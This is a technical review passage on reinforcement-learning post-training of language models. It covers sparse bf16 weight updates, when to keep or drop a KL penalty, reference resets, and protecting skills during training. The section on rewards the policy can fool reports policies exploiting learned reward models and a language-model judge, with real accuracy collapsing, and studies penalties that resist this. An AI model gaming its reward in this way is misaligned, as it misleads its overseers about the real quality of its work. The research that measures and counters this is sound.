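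A weight matrix stretches its inputs by different amounts in different directions. These amounts are its singular values, and the directions with the largest ones, called principal directions, account for much of the matrix's effect. In the models that Zhu's team compared, reinforcement learning left the singular values almost unchanged and barely rotated the principal directions, while SFT changed both much more.

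The same contrast appeared in individual weights. The team rebuilt each matrix from its principal directions alone and called the largest entries in the result the principal weights. Reinforcement learning changed fewer principal weights, and more weights of small magnitude, than expected by chance. After 320 steps, a model trained only on the principal weights averaged 53.8% on four math benchmarks, compared with 55.4% when training only the other half of the weights and 57.4% when training all of them.

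To test whether the pretrained weights were responsible for the pattern, the team altered two layers of Qwen3-4B-Base without changing what those layers computed. They rotated the coordinates between each attention layer's value matrix and the output matrix that follows it, then undid the rotation in the output matrix. This changes nearly all the numbers in the two matrices but not the layer's output. In one of the two layers, the team also shuffled the order of the attention heads, which are the layer's parallel units. After reinforcement learning, the positions of the changed weights in the altered layers matched those from an unaltered model no better than chance. In all the other layers, the overlap stayed high.

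### Whether small weights explain the pattern

Zhu's team calls the rotation experiment strong causal evidence that the geometry of the pretrained model steers the updates. Rounding to bf16 offers a simpler explanation. A small weight needs only a small update to reach the next bf16 value, so if every weight received an update of similar size, only the small weights' stored values would change. Runs from the same base model start with the same small weights, so they would change many of the same positions.

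This effect could be large enough to produce the overlap between seeds. Suppose half the weights are small enough to change in 66% of runs, while the other half change in only 7%. Then two unrelated runs each change about 36.5% of the weights, and about 60% of the weights changed in one also change in the other. Mukherjee and colleagues found similar figures with two seeds. The baselines in both studies assume that every weight is equally likely to change, so they do not account for this effect.

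Principal weights tend to be large, so rounding would also make training appear to avoid them. Rounding could even explain why training only the principal weights worked badly, since it hides more of the movement of large weights. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that small weights change more easily and that this accounts for much of the remaining overlap between changed and principal weights. But they do not compare principal weights with other weights of the same size, which would distinguish the two explanations.

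The rotation experiment has the same weakness. Rotating the coordinates also redistributes the small entries, so a pattern that depended only on the size of the weights would disappear too. Shuffling the heads moves the weights to new positions. The rotation also leaves each matrix's singular values unchanged, so it preserves the property that the team emphasizes elsewhere. The experiment shows that the positions depend on the numbers stored in the base model, but not which property of those numbers matters.

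The team also replies that precision alone cannot explain the sparsity, because its training software keeps the optimizer state and gradient sums in float32. Hu's measurements weaken this argument. In the runs Hu measured, the master weights were also in float32 and nearly all of them changed, but changes to the bf16 weights were still sparse because the rounding came afterwards.

Still, rounding affects SFT as well, and SFT changes most of the weights. Something must make its updates large enough to show.

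### Learning rates and updates that cancel

Part of the answer is that SFT often uses a higher learning rate. In *On the Geometry of On-Policy Distillation*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) applied Zhu's measurements to SFT, reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation, which works like self-distillation but with a stronger model as the teacher. They first trained Qwen3-8B-Base with SFT. They then started two separate runs from the resulting checkpoint, one using GRPO without a KL penalty and the other using distillation from a 32-billion-parameter teacher. Both runs used the same math prompts.

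| Training | Unchanged bf16 weights | Rotation of principal directions in a typical layer | Peak learning rate | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 8.1% | more than 10° | 0.00001 | about 5,400 |
| On-policy distillation | 51.6% | about 1° | 0.000001 | about 300 |
| GRPO, β = 0 | 77.2% | less than 0.5° | 0.000001 | about 1,000 |

SFT ran for more than five times as many steps as GRPO, at up to ten times the learning rate. No singular value can change by more than the spectral norm of the update, so a method that moves the weights less will also preserve the singular values better. The contrast in this table is therefore weak evidence that SFT and GRPO differ in kind.

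Distillation and GRPO make a better comparison because both started from the same checkpoint, used the same learning rate, and trained on the model's own responses. Distillation changed twice as many weights as GRPO in fewer steps, and its total weight change was also larger. So neither on-policy data nor the learning rate explains the difference.

Whether a stored weight changes probably depends on whether successive updates point the same way. Suppose Adam moves a weight near 0.02 by 0.000001 in each of 1,200 updates, about as many as in one of Zhu's runs. If all the updates point the same way, the weight moves by 0.0012, about ten times the gap between neighboring bf16 values. If their directions are random, it typically moves by only 0.000035, which is too little to reach the midpoint to the next bf16 value, so the stored weight usually stays the same.

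*Do We Need Adam?* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) measured how closely the direction of each new gradient matched the running average of earlier ones. The cosine similarity was 0.997 in SFT, so the directions were almost the same, and −0.007 in reinforcement learning, so they were essentially unrelated. The updates in SFT therefore add up, while most of the movement in reinforcement learning cancels out. In distillation, a teacher corrects every token, which presumably gives a steadier direction than GRPO's single reward per response. That would explain why distillation changes more weights than GRPO.

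This also fits the earlier finding that SFT on a model's own answers changes few weights. If the model already assigns the text high probability, little pushes it steadily in one direction. Even when Miahi and Belilovsky used samples up to 31 steps old, more than 98.5% of the bf16 weights stayed the same at each step.

Rounding causes the sparsity, since the same run's weight changes are dense before rounding and sparse after it. The number of changes that survive rounding depends on the learning rate and on how much the method's updates add up. Zhu's team is right that reinforcement learning and SFT differ before rounding. The team's stronger claim, that pretrained geometry directs the updates to particular places, needs a test that compares weights of equal size or uses the float32 master copy.

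Zhu's team concluded that reinforcement learning avoids the weights to which the outputs are most sensitive, but they used principal weights as a stand-in for those weights. Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026), in *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher*, estimated sensitivity more directly, from each weight's diagonal entry in the Fisher matrix of Qwen3-1.7B-Base. The most sensitive 1% of weights included 47% of the weights with the largest 1% of gradients, compared with the 1% expected by chance. The gradients of reinforcement learning therefore do not avoid the sensitive weights, and principal weights may be a poor stand-in for them. The updates might still avoid them, because Adam rescales gradients and a large gradient need not produce a large step.

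### Sending only the changed weights

The sparsity of bf16 updates can reduce the amount of data sent between machines during training. Large reinforcement learning systems often generate responses on separate machines, so the trainer must keep sending them new weights. A full bf16 copy of a model with 7 billion parameters takes 14 gigabytes. Miahi and Belilovsky send only the positions and new values of the weights that have changed, which takes about 140 megabytes. The receiving machines end up with exactly the same bf16 weights as the trainer.

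Hu and colleagues extended the approach to larger models. In a 500-step run with a 30-billion-parameter model, the reconstructed weights matched the trainer's bit for bit at every transfer. For a 106-billion-parameter model on an ordinary network connection, the time per transfer fell from 45.6 to 2.3 seconds. In models with up to 671 billion parameters, at least 98% of the bf16 weights stayed the same between transfers.

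Their system has to pick out individual weights, because about 95% of the weight arrays contained at least one change at every transfer. By the tenth transfer, roughly three-quarters of the weights that changed had already changed in an earlier one. We would expect this if small weights repeatedly crossed rounding boundaries, but also if training kept updating an important part of the network.

Lossless transfer works because changes that exist only in the float32 master copy have no effect on the next response. They can affect later responses once enough of them accumulate, so Miahi and Belilovsky never discard them. Their second method lets several trainers work on the same model. Each trainer stores the updates that are too small to send and adds them to the next round. This method performed as well as a standard method that sends everything, and in the largest test it sent less than a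 seventeenth as much data.

### Few changed weights and large changes in behavior

When a model computes with bf16 weights, everything it learns must come from the minority of weights whose rounded values change. A small minority is evidently enough to make a model much better at mathematics, so the number of changed weights can't be a good measure of how much its behavior has changed.

The clearest evidence comes from the optimizer study by Mukherjee and colleagues, who trained Qwen3-8B on math problems using GRPO with either AdamW, a common version of Adam, or plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD). AdamW changed 8.7% of the weights and SGD about 0.01%. With responses of up to 8,000 tokens, the AdamW model averaged 69.5% on six benchmarks and the SGD model 70.0%. The SGD updates also had less than a third of the effective rank of the AdamW updates, so the nearly full rank in the 2025 study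 is not a general property of reinforcement learning either.

SGD changes so few weights because it moves each one in proportion to its gradient, while Adam moves nearly all of them by similar amounts. Zhang and colleagues derive a limit on these gradients. For weight i,

|gᵢ| ≤ s √Fᵢ,

where gᵢ is the expected gradient and Fᵢ is the weight's sensitivity. In reinforcement learning, s is the square root of the average reward variance, which is at most 0.5 when the reward is 1 or 0. Under SGD, a weight that hardly affects the model's outputs therefore hardly moves. In SFT, s depends on how much more probable the training responses are under their source than under the model, and it can be enormous if they come from somewhere else.

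Zhang's group then used the sensitivities to choose which weights to train. This choice did not require a completed training run, unlike the frozen-subnetwork test in the 2025 study. The base model scored 22.7% on 500 math problems. Training only the most sensitive 0.1% of its weights produced 85% of the improvement from training all of them, and training the most sensitive 5% produced 99%. Random selections of the same size did much worse.

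The approximation for a small KL given earlier, ½ΔᵀFΔ, does not include the number of changed weights. Suppose a model has a million weights, each with a sensitivity of 1, and ignore interactions between them. Moving every weight by 0.00001 then produces a KL of 0.00005 nats, the same as moving a single weight by 0.01.

Shen and colleagues found that the weight change from on-policy distillation was mostly low-rank, concentrated in a few directions, even though the total change was larger than under GRPO. After about a fifth of the run, they chose 16 directions per matrix and restricted the rest of training to them. Distillation worked as well as before, but SFT got worse. Training on responses from another policy barely affected how concentrated the change was.

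Sparsity is also a poor guide to forgetting. In float32, Shenfeld's models lost all their sparsity but performed the same, and the size of the weight change predicted forgetting poorly in their small network. SFT on a model's own answers changed less than 9% of the weights in Mukherjee and colleagues' experiment, but a similar procedure caused severe forgetting in *Retaining by Doing*. The models and settings differed, so the two results are not a direct test, but they make it risky to assume that a model has kept its old skills because most of its weights are the same.

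## When the model drifts, and what an explicit KL penalty adds

The developers who dropped the KL penalty in 2025 did not expect their models to stay close to the base model. *DAPO* (2025), the paper on ByteDance's variant of GRPO, describes the penalty as a tool for chat training, where the developer wants to match human preferences without moving the model far. A model that learns to reason at length can end up far from its initial distribution, so the paper calls the restriction unnecessary. This explains why the penalty would hinder training, but not why training is safe without it.

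*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced Dr. GRPO, argues that developers can set β to 0 when a rule checks the final answer, which saves the memory and computation that the reference model needs. A learned reward model is trained on responses from the reference policy, so its scores are reliable only for similar text, and the KL penalty keeps the policy within that range, whereas a rule works equally well on any text. But this argument covers only the accuracy of the reward, and a program that checks math answers doesn't measure whether the model has become worse at conversation.

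### Runs with and without the penalty

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared training with and without a KL penalty in *Open-Reasoner-Zero*. They trained Qwen 2.5 7B using PPO, with a reward of 1 for an exact match with the reference answer. In some runs they added a KL term to the loss, and in others they subtracted the KL from the reward. The run with neither was the most stable and had the best average score on two math benchmarks and GPQA-Diamond. The paper shows these results as curves and doesn't report how far each model moved in KL. The penalties may have hurt because they kept the models close to the base model, or because the group chose poor coefficients.

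The group also trained a 32-billion-parameter model for about 1,200 steps with no penalty. They made one policy update per batch, so clipping had no effect either, and little besides a low learning rate limited how far the policy moved. The model's score still rose from 83.3 to 84.9 on MMLU and from 55.1 to 74.4 on the harder MMLU-Pro. This is good evidence that a long KL-free run can leave general knowledge intact. But both scores depend partly on reasoning, which the training improved, and the group did not test conversation or writing.

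*DAPO* has no such comparison. It credits the rise in its AIME 2024 score from 30 to 50 to five changes other than removing the penalty. Other groups copied the removal anyway. *UloRL* (2025) adopted it for training on very long outputs, and *An Iterative Test-and-Repair Framework for Competitive Code Generation* (2026) uses DAPO's objective, without a KL term, to train models that test and fix programs.

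By contrast, *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that training on visual-spatial questions easily collapsed without a KL penalty, and that a β of only 0.0001 prevented this. At that strength, a response loses only 0.1 of reward when its log-probability is 1,000 nats lower under the base model than under the trained one, so the penalty can't have kept the model close to its base in any useful sense.

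The KL penalty may have helped by letting the model recover from drift. When every response in a group fails, GRPO gets no gradient from the reward, but the penalty still pulls the policy toward the base model. Adam rescales small gradients, so even a tiny penalty can then produce steps of normal size. The KL-free runs that Lai and colleagues had to restart also involved a model that processes images. Two cases are too few to show that such models need a penalty, but they are a reason to test a small one.

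### Current practice

Training recipes for math and code with automatic checks now often omit the KL penalty. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) cites the 2025 reports on GLM-4.5 and Olmo as further examples. Some recipes with rule-based rewards still use the penalty. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) kept it when training a range of open base models with the R1-Zero recipe, and *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model* (2025) used a comparatively large β of 0.04, with responses of at most 700 tokens.

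Huang and colleagues find little consensus on core algorithmic choices among the recipes for leading open models. The Tülu 3 recipe ties the policy to a fixed reference, while DeepSeek's procedures and ProRL update the reference during training.

Some methods regularize the policy without a separate KL term. Moonshot, the company behind the Kimi models, trained Kimi K1.5 and K2 with a loss of the form

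[(1/η) log(π/π_t) − R + b]²,

where π_t is the policy at the start of the round, b is a baseline and η sets the strength. The loss is small when the policy's log-ratio to π_t matches η times the response's advantage, so the policy changes only as much as the rewards justify. Huang and colleagues list KARL, a 2026 method for training agents that search for knowledge, among the methods with the same kind of loss. Whether a recipe has a KL term in its code is therefore a poor guide to how tightly it restrains each round of training.

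### Rewards that the policy can fool

Reinforcement learning's tendency to find the high-scoring policy nearest the base model can do harm when the reward model is learned. Suppose a base model gives an excellent answer 1% of the time, and 4% of the time gives a poor answer that the reward model scores just as highly. All other answers score zero. The nearest policy with a perfect score keeps the 1:4 ratio of excellent to poor answers, so 80% of its answers are poor. Its KL divergence from the base model is −ln 0.05 = 3.0 nats, compared with at least 4.6 nats for a policy that gives only excellent answers.

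At the optimum, a KL penalty multiplies the probability of both kinds of answer by the same factor, so the model still gives four poor answers for every excellent one, whatever the value of β. A larger β only makes both kinds rarer.

The classic experiment on this problem is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022). They used a large reward model in place of human judges, trained smaller reward models on its preferences, and then optimized policies against the smaller models. As the policy moved away from its starting point, the large model's score rose, peaked and fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising. For reinforcement learning, the large model's score followed

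d (a − b ln d),

where d is the square root of the reverse KL, and a and b depend on the reward model. This curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1). With a KL penalty, training settled at a smaller distance, but the true score at any given distance was no higher than without one. Gao and colleagues compared the effect to early stopping, and cautioned that it might depend on the training settings.

In theory, natural gradient training without a KL penalty passes through the policies that would be optimal under weaker and weaker penalties, so stopping it early gives the same policy as fully optimizing with some penalty. Ordinary gradient training follows a different path, so the match may not be exact in a language model.

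Ackermann and colleagues try to change the path. They reason that when a policy exploits a reward model, it often sits on a sharp peak, where a small change to the response would greatly change the score. The true quality of an answer seldom changes so abruptly. Let P be the probability that two responses sampled from the policy are similar but have proxy scores more than K apart, and let m be the largest difference in true quality between responses that similar. The reward model's loss on comparisons then exceeds the best possible loss by at least

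2 [σ(K) − σ(m)]² P,

where σ is the logistic function and K is larger than m. To avoid such peaks, they penalize the squared length of the policy gradient. Their method estimates the effect of this penalty by computing the gradient a second time at slightly shifted weights.

The method outperformed a KL penalty whether the reward came from a learned reward model, rule-based math checks or a language model judge. In one run, a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained on grade-school math, with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model grading its answers. Although the judge could see the correct answers, the smaller model learned to exploit it, and its real accuracy collapsed as the gradient norm rose. The new penalty prevented this collapse. A reward that compares answers with a known solution can therefore still be easy to exploit if a language model makes the comparison.

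Ackermann and colleagues also found that resetting the reference policy worked better than a fixed or scheduled β on a summarization task. This counts against the usual account, that the penalty helps by keeping the policy close to the responses that trained the reward model. Resets let the policy move farther from those responses, so if distance alone made the scores unreliable, resets should have made things worse. The sharpness account fits better, but its proof assumes continuous actions with Gaussian noise, and text is discrete. The account also doesn't cover broad regions where the reward model is consistently wrong. For example, a penalty on sharp peaks may not help if the reward model overrates every long answer.

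### Garbled and mixed-language text

The reports of unreadable output don't clearly show that the missing KL penalty is the cause. *DAPO* describes gibberish and repeated words in very long responses, but attributes them to the way GRPO averages the loss. GRPO gives each response the same total weight, so each token in a long response has little effect on the loss, and training barely discourages bad passages there. Response length and entropy kept rising until the researchers gave every token equal weight.

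A KL penalty would also have discouraged the gibberish, because the base model gives it a low probability. It would have done less to discourage the repetition, because language models tend to give a high probability to repeating a phrase that has already appeared several times. A repeating response can therefore have a small KL.

DeepSeek's R1-Zero is the best-known case of a model mixing languages in its reasoning, which was also hard to read. DeepSeek trained it with a KL penalty and updated the reference model during training, so that kind of penalty doesn't prevent the problem. When training R1, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language.

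A reward that ignores the reasoning text does not train the model to keep it readable. The visual-spatial model sometimes left its reasoning section empty. When the researchers added a reward for length, some responses earned it by adding more empty sections. A better reward addresses such behavior more directly than a KL penalty, which discourages all unusual text, good or bad.

### Long runs and reference resets

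During a long training run, the distance from the base model can keep growing, so a fixed penalty takes up more and more of the objective. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated), a survey, says that standard training with a fixed reference stalls after a few hundred steps for this reason. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), a follow-up to ProRL, keeps the penalty but periodically replaces the reference with a recent copy of the policy and clears the optimizer's running averages at the same time.

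The researchers used the penalty mainly to keep the model from becoming too certain of a few responses. DAPO's techniques and a different sampling temperature slowed this loss of entropy, but the penalty had a stronger and more stable effect. They also expected it to keep the model from overfitting to accidental features of the reward. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* trained stably for 1,200 steps without any of these measures, so a penalty may be needed only in longer runs, or the need for it may depend on other settings.

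Resetting the reference model is a way to continue training, but it removes the KL penalty for all movement up to that point. The final policy can therefore be much farther from the base model than you would expect from β.

Huang and colleagues explain why they can still protect some of what the base model knows. With a fixed reference, the policy can come within ε of the highest possible reward only if β is roughly ε or smaller, which is too weak to prevent coverage collapse. With resets, each round only has to improve the policy a little, so β can be large. If every round ends exactly at its optimum, the average reward after t rounds falls short of the maximum by at most

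β ln C / t.

Here C is the average number of samples the base model needs to produce a best answer. The probability of a best answer never falls from one round to the next. With rewards of 1 or 0, the rounds follow the natural gradient's path, so the policy stays as close to the base model as a policy with its accuracy can be. Strong penalties with resets could thus give the result that Shenfeld and colleagues' theorem predicted for training without a penalty.

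The guarantee for inexact rounds is hard to meet. Suppose the base model needs two samples on every prompt, β is 1, and the developer will accept a shortfall of 0.05. The theorem then requires 28 rounds, each ending within about 0.000002 nats of its optimum. Even then, it guarantees only that on about three-quarters of prompts, the model gives a best answer at least half as often as the base model did. Recipes commonly take one to four gradient steps per round, which is unlikely to be enough to get that close to the optimum. Errors also carry over from each round to the next through the new reference.

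On a problem specially built so that plain policy gradient training needs exponentially many steps, a version of PPO with resets needs a number of steps that grows roughly as 1/ε³. The full proofs cover policies that adjust weights on fixed features, not networks whose features change during training. The proofs are a good reason to try larger penalties with resets, but Huang and colleagues have not tested this combination on a language model.

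### What the penalty costs

A penalty also lowers the success rate that the objective favors. For a base model that succeeds with probability q, *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* derives the success rate V at the optimum:

- reverse KL: ln[V/(1 − V)] = ln[q/(1 − q)] + 1/β;
- forward KL: V = ½ [1 − β + √((1 − β)² + 4βq)].

The next table applies these formulas to two base models.

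| Base model's success rate | β | Best success rate, reverse KL | Best success rate, forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 73.1% | 70.7% |
| 50% | 0.1 | 99.995% | 95.2% |
| 50% | 0.01 | almost exactly 100% | 99.5% |
| 1% | 1 | 2.7% | 10.0% |
| 1% | 0.1 | 99.6% | 90.1% |
| 1% | 0.01 | almost exactly 100% | 99.0% |

According to the paper, both optima always fall short of full accuracy. With the usual reverse KL penalty, the shortfall is negligible at the coefficients developers use. With a forward KL penalty, it is about β(1 − q), which is noticeable at β = 0.1.

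These limits apply when training changes only how often the model is right. In practice, training also changes the model's wording, which adds to the penalty. If the mean KL is 0.001 nats per token, a 700-token response has a total KL of 0.7 nats and a penalty of 0.028 at β = 0.04. For a 16,000-token response, the penalty is 0.64, while the reward for a correct answer is only 1. This growth with length probably explains better than the formulas why the penalty troubled developers of long reasoning models. It also suggests that a coefficient from a short-answer task may be far too strong for a long one.

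The reference model takes up memory and must compute a probability for every token of every response. A developer can avoid this by penalizing divergence from the checkpoint that generated the data, as Zhang does, because the system can store that checkpoint's probabilities during sampling. The penalty then limits how far the model moves in each round, but no longer keeps it close to the original model.

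Penalties on extra prompts slow training. On eight GPUs, the first training step of a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model took 205 seconds with plain GRPO and 293 to 323 seconds with the penalties in the plasticity paper. These penalties use additional math problems, so the model has to write more and longer responses. An ordinary penalty on responses the model has already written should add less time.

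### Protecting a chosen skill

The extra math problems served to protect the models' math skills while they learned to chat. The researchers first trained three Qwen3 models on math for 200 steps, then trained them to chat for 600 to 800 steps with a learned reward model. They applied KL penalties during chat training only to a stored set of up to 512 math prompts. The table gives each model's average score on three math tests.

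| Model | Before chat training | After, no penalty | After, reverse KL | After, forward KL | After, KL on correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 45.9 | 4.1 | 34.4 | 35.8 | 36.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 58.6 | 35.0 | 41.2 | 52.1 | 52.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 69.8 | 56.0 | 23.6 | 62.3 | 62.2 |

The losses without a penalty are much larger than in most KL-free experiments with verifiable rewards. Math skills declined even though the training used on-policy data and no stronger teacher. The cause may be the learned reward, the length of the chat training, or the contrast between short chat answers and long math solutions. The experiment doesn't separate these causes, but it shows that KL-free reinforcement learning doesn't always preserve old skills.

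The largest model did worse at mathematics and earned a lower chat reward with the reverse KL penalty than with no penalty. The researchers had chosen the penalty's coefficient, 0.001, on the 1.7-billion-parameter model, where it was the smallest of the three values they tried. A weaker penalty might have worked better, so the result is poor evidence against reverse KL in general. It does show that a coefficient tuned on one model can fail badly on another.

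Forward KL was more reliable in these runs. Restricting it to the distribution over correct answers lets the model move away from wrong answers and raise its success rate without being penalized. A simpler method, a form of replay, did about as well. The researchers stored correct answers the model gave before chat training and kept training on them. Math scores were 36.8, 52.2 and 62.2 for the three models, but the chat reward was 5 points lower on the smallest model and slightly lower on the other two.

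None of these methods protected the chat training from an unreliable reward. Without a penalty, the smallest model finished with a chat reward of 74.0, compared with 37.5 and 49.1 for the larger ones. It trained for 200 more steps than they did, but a 0.6-billion-parameter model is unlikely to have become the best at chat. It probably found features that the reward model overrates. With the penalty on correct math answers, its chat reward was still 74.4. In a separate check that excluded ties, GPT-5.6 Sol and the reward model preferred the same response in 75% of pairs.

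*The Choice of Divergence* (2025) also divides the penalty between sets of prompts. One version uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares the base model and the trained model with the average of the two. It computes the base model's comparison on one set of prompts and the trained model's on another. The Jensen–Shannon divergence can't exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats, so a few extreme outputs can't dominate it as they can forward KL.

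### When to keep, weaken or drop the penalty

The evidence favors dropping the penalty when a reliable program checks the answers and the developer cares mostly about reasoning. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* got its best results without the penalty, and in most earlier comparisons with such rewards, removing it made little difference to forgetting. The case for dropping it is strongest for a base model without instruction tuning, which has fewer learned behaviors to lose. The case is also fairly strong for long responses, where penalties for harmless changes of wording add up.

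A small penalty makes sense if KL-free runs collapse. The visual-spatial result suggests starting with a coefficient as low as 0.0001, since the aim is to recover from failed updates, not to keep the outputs close. For runs of thousands of steps, resetting the reference model is better than keeping it fixed, as long as the developer doesn't rely on resets to preserve the original model. Neither a small penalty nor a reset ensures variety among correct answers, because gradient ascent can reduce that variety even under a weak penalty.

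When the judge is a learned reward model or a language model, a stronger KL penalty is a sensible default because the policy then learns to exploit the judge's errors more slowly. The policy can still exploit them, so the developer also needs a measure of quality that training can't influence, such as fresh human ratings, and should stop training when that measure begins to fall. Early stopping can achieve much the same as a penalty without extra overhead, but only if someone checks often enough. A rising gradient norm might serve as an easily computed warning between checks, although the evidence for it comes mainly from small models.

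If the developer can name the skill to protect, training on prompts for that skill is better than limiting how much the model learns on the new task. Replaying the model's own correct answers is the simplest option and did nearly as well as the more elaborate penalties. It requires knowing in advance which skills matter, so a broad KL penalty is still useful when the developer can't list them. A broad penalty is least suitable when the new task is far from what the base model can do, because a β large enough to keep the model close to the base model would also keep it from learning the task.
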